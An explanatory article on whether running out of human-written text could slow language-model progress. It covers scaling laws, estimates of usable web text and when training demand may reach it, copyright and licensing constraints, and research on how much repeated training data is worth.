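# How a shortage of training data could delay advanced AI, and what that would mean for promises to investors and the public

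## Why AI progress has depended on data, and the argument from shortage to delay

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that predict text. Developers build these models in stages. In the first and largest stage, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each piece from the pieces before it. Through the early 2020s, developers improved their models largely by using more computation, larger models and more text in this stage. But the supply of human-written text is limited, and some researchers argue that a shortage will slow AI progress and delay very capable systems. If they are right, investors and members of the public who have planned around earlier arrival dates have reason to reconsider their plans.

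### What pretraining does

Text enters the model as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of about 0.8 words per token in English. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token the human writer used, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It does this trillions of times. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use ordinary web pages at this scale.

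Researchers measure a model's predictions by its loss, an average penalty that grows as the model gives the actual next token less probability. A loss of 1.97 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, taken as a geometric average. As loss has improved, models have also tended to get better at tasks such as passing exams and writing programs, though loss does not measure those abilities directly.

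In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell predictably as long as model size and data grew together. Returns diminished when they held either one fixed. They nonetheless advised a developer with ten times the compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) to make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

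Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model twice the size needs twice the text. The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan's group had shrunk the nudges to the parameters on one fixed schedule, whatever the length of the run, which made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same compute as Gopher and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0.

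### The scaling law and the error that size cannot remove

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. The one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed has this form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from finished training runs. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added because the model has a finite size, and the third is the loss added because it was trained on a finite sample of text.

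If a developer keeps enlarging the model (N) without adding training data (D), A/N^a shrinks towards zero but B/D^b does not change, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^b.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives the following results for different model sizes and datasets.

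| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| without limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the third and last rows use the same compute, a hundred times Chinchilla's. The developer with fresh text reaches a loss of 1.886. The developer without it reaches 1.909 and could not get down to 1.886 with a model of any size. Gaps this small matter, because the same constants put Gopher at 2.00, less than 0.03 above Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

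The table extrapolates from training runs that stopped at around 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and the standard error on B is more than half of B itself. The equation also has rivals, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Hoffmann approach as widely used. In tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), a newer law more than halved the older one's error when predicting runs on larger datasets (0.88 against 1.98 on one collection of runs). The floor does not depend on these details. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, size and data interact differently, but letting N grow without limit still leaves a remainder that only more data can reduce. A more serious restriction is that Hoffmann's models saw each token at most once, so D counts only fresh text and the formula cannot be used to estimate how much a second pass over the same data would help.

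This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a fixed compute budget, the best split between model size and data is the one at which a little more of either would reduce the loss equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, because the fitted a and b are nearly the same, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is nearly constant for any budget. The rule is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 had one or two tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had about 1,900, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers overtrain small models on purpose because a small model is cheaper to run once customers are using it.

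In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used the rule to project that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens of training data, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated the total usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens.

### How the worry became public

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist first drew the conclusion in a 2022 post called *chinchilla's wild implications*. By September of that year, Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, had asked what the result meant for predicted dates. In November, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The same Epoch AI team put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about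 20 per cent, but this figure was repeated less often than the date. In 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a 10 per cent chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data. A newsletter in The Information reported a forecast from Stanford's AI Index that good text would probably run out within the year. In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI revised their estimate and expected models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. On 12 December a feature in *Nature* reported that researchers had nearly exhausted the internet's data. The next day Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that the field had reached "peak data". He said that "we have but one internet" and called data the fossil fuel of AI, as Computing reported in *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable,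 warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

The first version of the worry relied on inaccurate constants. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* points out that Nostalgebraist used the ones Hoffmann and colleagues published. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the errors in these to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. With the original constants, even unrounded, the penalty for limited data at Chinchilla's scale is about 0.14, well above the 0.085 for limited model size. With the corrected constants, the two penalties are nearly equal. Data therefore looked like a much tighter limit in 2022 than it was, and the correction makes the shortage milder but doesn't remove it.

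### What it means for a date to move

In this debate, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI first reaches a stated level of ability. The level must be stated because "advanced AI" can mean many things. One milestone in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) is the "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The distribution can also be summarised by different dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, when the milestone is most likely to arrive, from the median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. A forecaster could think 2029 the most likely single year and still have a median of 2033, because many later years each carry a little probability. The group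 wrote the post partly because newspapers had reported a prediction based on one member's settings as another member's view.

A possible but uncertain data shortage would mainly raise the probability that advanced AI arrives late. The median forecast date would then move later, though the most likely year might stay the same. Someone citing the median could therefore report the revised forecast as "delayed by three years", while someone citing the most likely year could report it as "unchanged".

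Public statements about when advanced AI will arrive can also be forecasts, targets or promises. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability attached, and it should change with new evidence about data. A company that announces it aims to build a certain system by a certain year has set a target, which it can keep even after its own staff come to doubt they will meet it. Someone who makes a promise invites others to rely on it and owes them something if it fails. Problems arise when listeners mistake a target for a forecast, or a forecast for a promise.

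### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for revising expectations runs as follows.

1. Developers' demand for human-written text is outgrowing the supply.
2. Training repeatedly on the same text does not make up the difference.
3. Nor do other kinds of data, such as text written by models.
4. AI capabilities will therefore advance more slowly than they otherwise would have.
5. The predicted dates for advanced AI should therefore move later.
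6. Investors and the public are relying on the earlier dates.
7. Those expectations therefore need revising, and the people who encouraged them should say so.

Each premise of this argument can fail separately, though people often treat the argument as one claim. The best-known sources for the shortage do not conclude that it will delay advanced AI. Villalobos and colleagues argue for the first premise at length, then conclude that better data efficiency, synthetic data and learning from other kinds of data will probably overcome the bottleneck. Sutskever suggested in his talk that AI could generate new data, or that models could weigh several answers before choosing one, and he said that superintelligent machines "obviously" lie ahead, as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Anyone who cites either of them for a delay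 needs other support for the third premise.

The first premise rests on a mismatch in growth rates. According to the feature in *Nature*, usable web text grows by less than 10 per cent a year while training datasets more than double. The premise looks solid while that mismatch lasts, but demand will catch up with the supply of text only if it keeps growing, and a developer who runs short of chips first will not run out of text. The second and third premises are empirical, and experiments can partly test them. For the fourth to hold, there must be a shortage and progress must still depend on pretraining. Developers now also improve models by other means, such as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct results.

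The fifth premise fails if forecasters have already allowed for a slowdown, because the argument would then count the same bad news twice. The sixth could fail because an investor may be paying for this year's revenue with no particular date in mind. The last premise is about what people owe one another, so measuring losses can't settle it.

The argument has seven steps. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the whole argument has about a 21 per cent chance. The later steps could hold even if the earlier ones failed, because a shortage of chips, electricity or money could also slow AI, as could a developer pausing for safety. In any of these cases, advanced AI would be delayed and expectations would need revising, although plenty of training text would remain unused.

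## How much usable text exists and when demand could reach it

Whether text is running short depends on how much human-written text developers could train on and how much the largest training run uses. Villalobos and colleagues estimated both in 2024 and projected that demand would reach supply between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028. Their method is simple enough to redo by hand, so readers can see which inputs the date depends on and which hardly matter.

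### Counting the text on the web

The estimate starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. In slightly simplified notation, the text available in year y is

S(y) = P × b × t × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

P is the number of pages, b is the average number of bytes of plain text per page, t is the number of tokens per byte, and g is the yearly growth of the total.

Google does not publish the number of pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each appears in a large clean sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Some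 of the uncertainty arises because Google's programming interface reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same word. The estimate uses the higher counts.

The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about four bytes. Multiplying the middle values gives 250 billion pages × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure of 510 trillion is higher because it is the median of a simulation that draws each factor from a range. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated two other stocks of text, one narrower and one wider.

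| Collection | Tokens (trillions) | 95% interval (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Most public training datasets begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by a non-profit organisation. The estimate for the whole web also includes closed platforms and private messages, and the evidence for it is much thinner. Facebook's three billion users write about 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook draws 3.6 per cent of web traffic, so if text were proportional to traffic, the web's closed part would hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation using Reddit gives 140 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues averaged four such results and claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. They also doubted that developers could use this text,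 because training on private messages would gravely violate their senders' privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies each hold part of it.

The growth term is small. The number of pages in Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for years, although the number of internet users grows by about 1.8 per cent a year. Pages may disappear almost as fast as people write new ones. Most studies find that between 2 and 16 per cent of links break each year. Google may also hold its index to a fixed size to save money.

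### From existing text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, menus, duplicated pages and lists of products. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough for training. The public dataset FineWeb allows a rough check. *ExPe* (2025), an unrelated paper that trained on part of FineWeb, describes it as over 15 trillion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated English from Common Crawl. About 45 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, which would make its English text about 58 trillion tokens. FineWeb's makers therefore kept about 26 per cent, near the middle of the assumed range. But the share is partly a choice, because a developer who needs more text can accept worse pages.

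The second adjustment is for repetition. Developers can pass over the same text several times before it stops helping, and Villalobos and colleagues took this to be worth three to five times as much text. With a middle value for each range, the effective stock is

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

This agrees with the paper's projection, in which datasets reach the size of the stock at around 400 trillion tokens. The summary that Villalobos and colleagues published on Epoch AI's website gives a stock of about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 400 trillion figure falls within that interval, and using 300 trillion instead brings the date forward by only four months.

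Libraries are another source of text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 242 billion tokens made from Harvard Library's digitised collections. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the 102 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web, before repetition. At the rate demand has been growing, it would delay the shortage by one day. Books may be more valuable per token than web pages, but they would have to be hundreds of times more valuable to change the forecast.

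Images and video are larger sources of data than text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the video on the web is equivalent to roughly a quadrillion text tokens, assuming that one second of video carries as much useful information as 30 tokens. They called this an upper bound because most of what a language model could learn from a video may be in the speech, and people speak at no more than four or five tokens a second.

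### When demand gets there

For demand, the 2024 paper averages two projections. The first extends the past growth of the largest datasets, about 2.4 times a year. The second starts from compute. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so a training run with C = 6 × N × D operations needs

D = √(20C/6) tokens.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 5 × 10^25 operations, for which the formula gives 13 trillion tokens. Under the same formula, a hundred times more compute requires only ten times more text, so demand for text grows more slowly than compute.

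Demand was 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and would have to grow fortyfold to reach 400 trillion. If it grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, that takes ln 40 ÷ ln 2.4, or about 4.2 years, so demand would get there in early 2028. Training a model at that point would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

The range from 2026 to 2032 is an 80 per cent interval that reflects uncertainty about both the stock of text and the growth in demand. If demand grew steadily at 2.4 times a year, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last until the second half of 2026 and a stock of 1,000 trillion until early 2029. The range extends past that mainly because demand could slow if power, chips or money limit compute before the text runs out.

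Overtraining, by contrast, makes demand reach the stock sooner. If a developer uses 100 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 the rule calls for, on the same compute budget, the model becomes √5 times smaller and the dataset √5, or about 2.2, times larger. Demand then reaches the stock about 11 months earlier, in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 makes the dataset ten times larger and would have brought the date forward to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought a factor of five reasonable for the largest models, because heavy overtraining is expensive at that scale. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of about ten.

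The following table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Stock half as large | about 9 months earlier |
| Stock ten times larger | 2.6 years later |
| Developers can use only Common Crawl | 1.6 years earlier |
| Developers can use the whole web | 2.1 years later |
| Stock grows by 10% a year | 6 months later |
| Overtraining by a factor of 5 | 11 months earlier |
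| Demand grows 3.7 times a year | 1.4 years earlier |
| Demand grows 1.5 times a year | 4.9 years later |

The forecast date is robust to large errors in the estimated stock of text, because exponential growth in demand would soon use up any extra supply. If Villalobos and colleagues missed half of the web's usable text, the date would be less than a year later. Errors in the growth rate of demand matter far more, and that rate is also the least settled input. The figure of 3.7 times a year comes from Epoch AI's page on dataset trends, whose records go back to 2010, when language datasets were tiny.

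Progress could continue for a while after demand met supply. A developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could keep enlarging its model until the lack of data caused nearly all of the remaining reducible error. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could improve the model as much as up to two further orders of magnitude of balanced scaling, in which model and data grow together, but would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They thought it could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years. If the text ran out in 2028, progress would plateau between 2031 and 2034, unless someone had found another source of data by then.

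### The earlier forecast and why it changed

In 2022 the same team, Villalobos and colleagues, had expected high-quality text to run out much sooner. Their two median estimates were early 2024 and mid-2024, and neither 90 per cent interval extended beyond 2025. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

The 2022 paper treated text as high-quality if it had passed some human test of usefulness, such as acceptance by editors and reviewers or votes from readers. The team estimated how much text there was in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. They reckoned that these sources made up 30 to 50 per cent of well-known training datasets, so they scaled the total up accordingly. This gave 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

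That forecast was roughly right about demand. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, so the largest datasets passed the estimated stock of high-quality text about when predicted. But the estimate was too low. Developers found plenty more good text, and within another year Alibaba had trained a model on 36 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, citing two findings from 2023. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which multiplied the stock of good text by about five. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models could learn from repeated text with little loss, which multiplied it by a further two to five. Other changes of method also contributed to the increase. With demand growing 2.4 times a year,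 a stock thirty times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which explains why the projected date moved from 2024 to 2028.

So the forecast moved because researchers learned to use text they had previously written off, while the web had hardly changed. Better filters could enlarge the usable share again, but they could not repeat the jump from 2022 to 2024. The new estimate already counts up to 40 per cent of the indexed web as usable, and even a perfect method of rescuing bad text could only multiply the assumed 20 per cent by five, delaying the shortage by about 1.8 years.

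### What developers have disclosed since

The 2024 forecast implies datasets of about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The next table lists some of the largest and most recent disclosed datasets. The 2026 data come from DeepSeek's V4 report and the rest from Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Developer | Date | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 |
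| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

Between April 2024 and April 2025, the largest disclosed dataset grew from 15 to 36 trillion tokens, matching the predicted 2.4-fold growth. No larger dataset has been disclosed since. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says it pretrained both V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 33 trillion for the larger one. Either figure is little more than half of what the forecast implies for 2026. Spread over two years, the increase from 15 to 36 trillion is about 1.5 times a year. At that pace, demand would reach 400 trillion tokens around 2032, at the late end of the published range.

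These counts also overstate the use of human text. Llama 4's dataset includes images and video, and Alibaba has said that some of Qwen3's text came from earlier Qwen models. By either standard, the largest disclosed dataset is less than a tenth of the effective stock, so developers that publish their figures seem unlikely to use up the stock by the early end of the 2026–2032 range.

The developers with the most compute no longer publish the sizes of their training datasets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld dataset sizes for several of their most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI's list does give a figure of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If correct, it would put demand well ahead of the forecast. But Epoch seems to have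 inferred the number from compute. Dividing the listed 4.9 × 10^24 operations by six times the 5.1 billion parameters that the model uses for each token gives about 160 trillion. Any compute that OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning would inflate an estimate made this way, so the figure is weak evidence of how much text the model was trained on.

Compute offers an indirect check on the secretive developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a run would reach 5 × 10^28 operations 2.9 years after Grok 4, which again points to 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because not all of the compute goes into pretraining. If half of it went into reinforcement learning, the need for text would fall by a factor of √2 and the date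 would be about five months later.

The median date hides the extra demand for text that comes from overtraining, which means training a model on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests, so that a smaller, cheaper-to-run model performs well. The rule assigns Grok 4 about 41 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on almost as many, 36 trillion, with about one per cent of Grok 4's compute. The rule fits Qwen3 only loosely, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Still, if xAI had used the same compute but matched Qwen3's ratio of tokens to active parameters, Grok 4 would have needed about 370 trillion tokens, nearly the whole effective stock. A shortage may therefore first limit how far developers can overtrain their largest models, and so how cheaply they can run them, some years before it limits how good those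 models can be.

No newer estimate has replaced the one from 2024. Stanford HAI repeats Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032 and notes that leading researchers have said the good text is already exhausted, but it offers no count of its own. It also reports a change that the 2024 model didn't include: more than half of newly published online content has come from AI since January 2025, according to the marketing firm Graphite. New pages therefore add less human text than before, and developers must work harder to filter them. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek screened its web data for "batched auto-generated and templated content". The effect on the projected date is small, because growth in the stock never delayed it by more than a few months, and text collected before chatbots became common is unaffected.

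A single developer may have access to much less text than the global total. Common Crawl has 130 trillion tokens, of which about 26 trillion would be usable at the 20 per cent rate. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both trained on more than that, so they must have run their own crawlers, loosened their filters, repeated some text or added text from other sources. Google has a larger supply because it already crawls the web for its search engine.

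### Text that exists and text that developers may use

All these figures count text that exists, whether or not its owners allow anyone to train on it. Website owners can refuse by putting instructions to crawlers in a file called robots.txt or by forbidding crawling in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of restriction across 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used datasets. The paper comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who audit training data. In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5 per cent of all the tokens in C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and about 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

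Losing 5 per cent of the stock of usable text would bring the calculated exhaustion date forward by three weeks. Losing 28 per cent would bring it forward by four and a half months, and losing 45 per cent by eight months. Website owners would have to withdraw 58 per cent of all usable text to bring it forward by a full year. Even a large withdrawal of web text therefore affects the date less than a modest change in the growth of demand.

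That calculation treats every token as equally valuable, so it understates the loss when sites restrict access. News organisations, forums and reference works have the most to lose from AI systems that answer questions in their place, and they also publish much of the text that developers most want. However, new restrictions do not remove the copies that developers already hold, and crawler operators can ignore robots.txt. The restrictions therefore mostly limit access to new text, and mostly affect developers that are new or that comply with them.

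Courts have so far restricted how developers obtain text more than whether they may train on it. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, the exception in American law that permits some copying without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for the future.

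Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in Meta's favour because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he also wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In November 2025, in a case brought against OpenAI by the German music rights society GEMA, a regional court in Munich held that song lyrics which a model had memorised and could reproduce were copies that needed a licence. These rulings come from lower courts in two countries and do not bind higher courts. If Chhabria's view prevailed, the effective stock of text would depend on what developers could afford to license.

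Licence prices vary widely. Stanford HAI describes a turn towards private sources, including the New York Times's May 2025 agreement to let Amazon train on its articles. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024, it had reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's publisher, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters put Google's licence for Reddit at about $60 million a year. HarperCollins offered its authors a deal worth $5,000 per book, shared between author and publisher, for three years of use by an AI company.

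Prices per token show the spread more clearly. Villalobos and colleagues put all the text on Reddit at about 600 billion tokens, so Google pays about $100 million a year per trillion tokens. A 100,000-word book has about 125,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take eight million books. Those books would cost $40 billion at HarperCollins's price, or $24 billion at the rate of Anthropic's settlement, which was compensation for piracy and not a market price. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy and scan printed copies for far less. However a developer acquired them, an extra trillion tokens would delay the exhaustion date by about four days.

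## What repeating the same text can and cannot replace

A developer that runs out of new text can still buy more chips. Researchers call training data-constrained when compute keeps growing but the amount of unique text does not. The developer can spend the extra compute on a larger model, but the amount of data still limits how far the loss can fall. The other option is to train on the same text again.

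A second pass over the same text helps because each token moves the parameters only slightly, so the first pass leaves a lot unlearned. After many passes, though, a model can reduce its training error by memorising particular documents, which doesn't help with documents it has never seen. Researchers check for this by measuring loss on text kept out of training. If that loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting.

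### The 2023 formula

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. They compared two models of 8.7 billion parameters that processed the same total number of tokens. One was trained on 178 billion different tokens once, and the other on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's final loss on held-out text was only 0.5 per cent higher.

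To generalise from such runs, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. The values then form a geometric series, which they approximated as

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D' is the number of fresh tokens that would have been as useful as the unique tokens and their repeats together. D' replaces D in the scaling law. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and a fit to 182 training runs gave 15.39. When R is small, D' is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as fresh text. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and D' approaches U × (1 + R*).

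For four passes, R is 3, and D' = U × (1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))), or about 3.7U. The last column of the table is the number of passes divided by their worth, which gives the compute required relative to training a model of the same size on fresh text.

| Passes | Worth, in multiples of the unique text | Compute relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
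| 16 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 16.36 | 6.1 |
| without limit | 16.39 | without limit |

A seventeenth pass adds a little over a third of what the first did, and a fortieth adds about 8 per cent. Villalobos and colleagues assume in their estimate of the data stock that repetition can increase it three- to fivefold. That corresponds to between three and six passes, well within the range where the table shows little loss from repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filling half of a dataset with Python code didn't hurt scores on 19 language tasks. They suggested doubling the data with code and then making four passes, which they expected to be about as good as having eight times as much unique text.

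### When another pass does harm

Under this formula, extra passes over the same text can stop helping but can never raise the loss. In practice they sometimes do raise it, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs where this happened out of their fit, expecting better training settings to prevent the problem.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the harm in. They trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. The 2023 formula for repeated data, fitted to these runs, explained only 58 per cent of the variation in loss among models that had repeated their data. Their alternative counts every repeated token as fresh and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

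L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

With its single new constant, P, this explained 95 per cent. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. There is therefore a best number of passes, at which the benefit of a little more repetition exactly matches the added penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

1 + R = (b × B × U^(1−b) / (P × N))^(1/(1+b))

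With the published constants, a model of 246 million parameters does best with about 8.5 passes over 200 million tokens, while a model of 1.13 billion parameters does best with about three passes over the same text.

Lovelace and colleagues also refitted R* in the older formula and got 7.8 on their own runs, 14.0 on runs with stronger protection against overfitting, and 23.8 on the runs that Muennighoff's group had published. At all three values, four passes are worth between 3.5 and 3.8 times the unique text, but the maximum from any number of passes ranges from about 9 times to about 25. The claim that text can never be worth more than 16 times its length therefore does not hold across these values. The projected date for the shortage is unaffected because it depends only on the first few passes.

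The two groups also gave opposite advice on spending extra compute. Muennighoff's group recommended smaller models and more passes, while Lovelace's group recommended larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to constants that the 2023 paper had taken from Hoffmann's runs. When they refitted those constants to the paper's own single-pass runs, the 2023 formula also predicted that larger models would do better. They then trained the model that was optimal under each law, given a dataset of 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. The older law's model, with 950 million parameters and seven passes, reached a perplexity of 19.3, compared with 17.7 for the newer law's model, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

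Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how loss falls with fresh data in models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. They used these measurements, rather than a fitted formula, to find how much fresh text would have matched each repeated run. A token in the second pass was equivalent to 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Repeating one chunk of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with runs that had the same repetition counts in a different order.

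They found that a fixed pool of text also limits how much compute is useful. With half a billion unique tokens, their fitted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and it rose with any further compute. Reaching that minimum takes about 43 times as much compute as training the best-sized model for a single pass. At that point, repeated tokens are worth about half as much as fresh ones, so the half billion tokens are equivalent to about 1.6 billion fresh tokens.

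Larger models tolerate fewer passes over the same text, but only when the amount of unique text stays fixed. On a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the unique text along with model size, the best number of passes barely changed. So far, developers have had enough new text to do the same. A shortage would stop them, and each larger model would then gain less from repetition than the one before it.

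### Getting more from the same text

The limit Chai and Xiong found depends on their training recipe, which they kept the same. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) changed the recipe in *Pre-training under infinite compute* to find out how good a model could get from fixed data with unlimited compute. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tuned the usual approach of repeating the data and enlarging the model. The loss stopped improving at 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

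Their main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, making it harder for the model to memorise details that rarely recur. It is a form of regularization, meaning a technique that limits overfitting. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated 3.43. The standard training method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that loss. That figure is extrapolated to an infinitely large model, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained already cut the text needed by a factor of 2.09.

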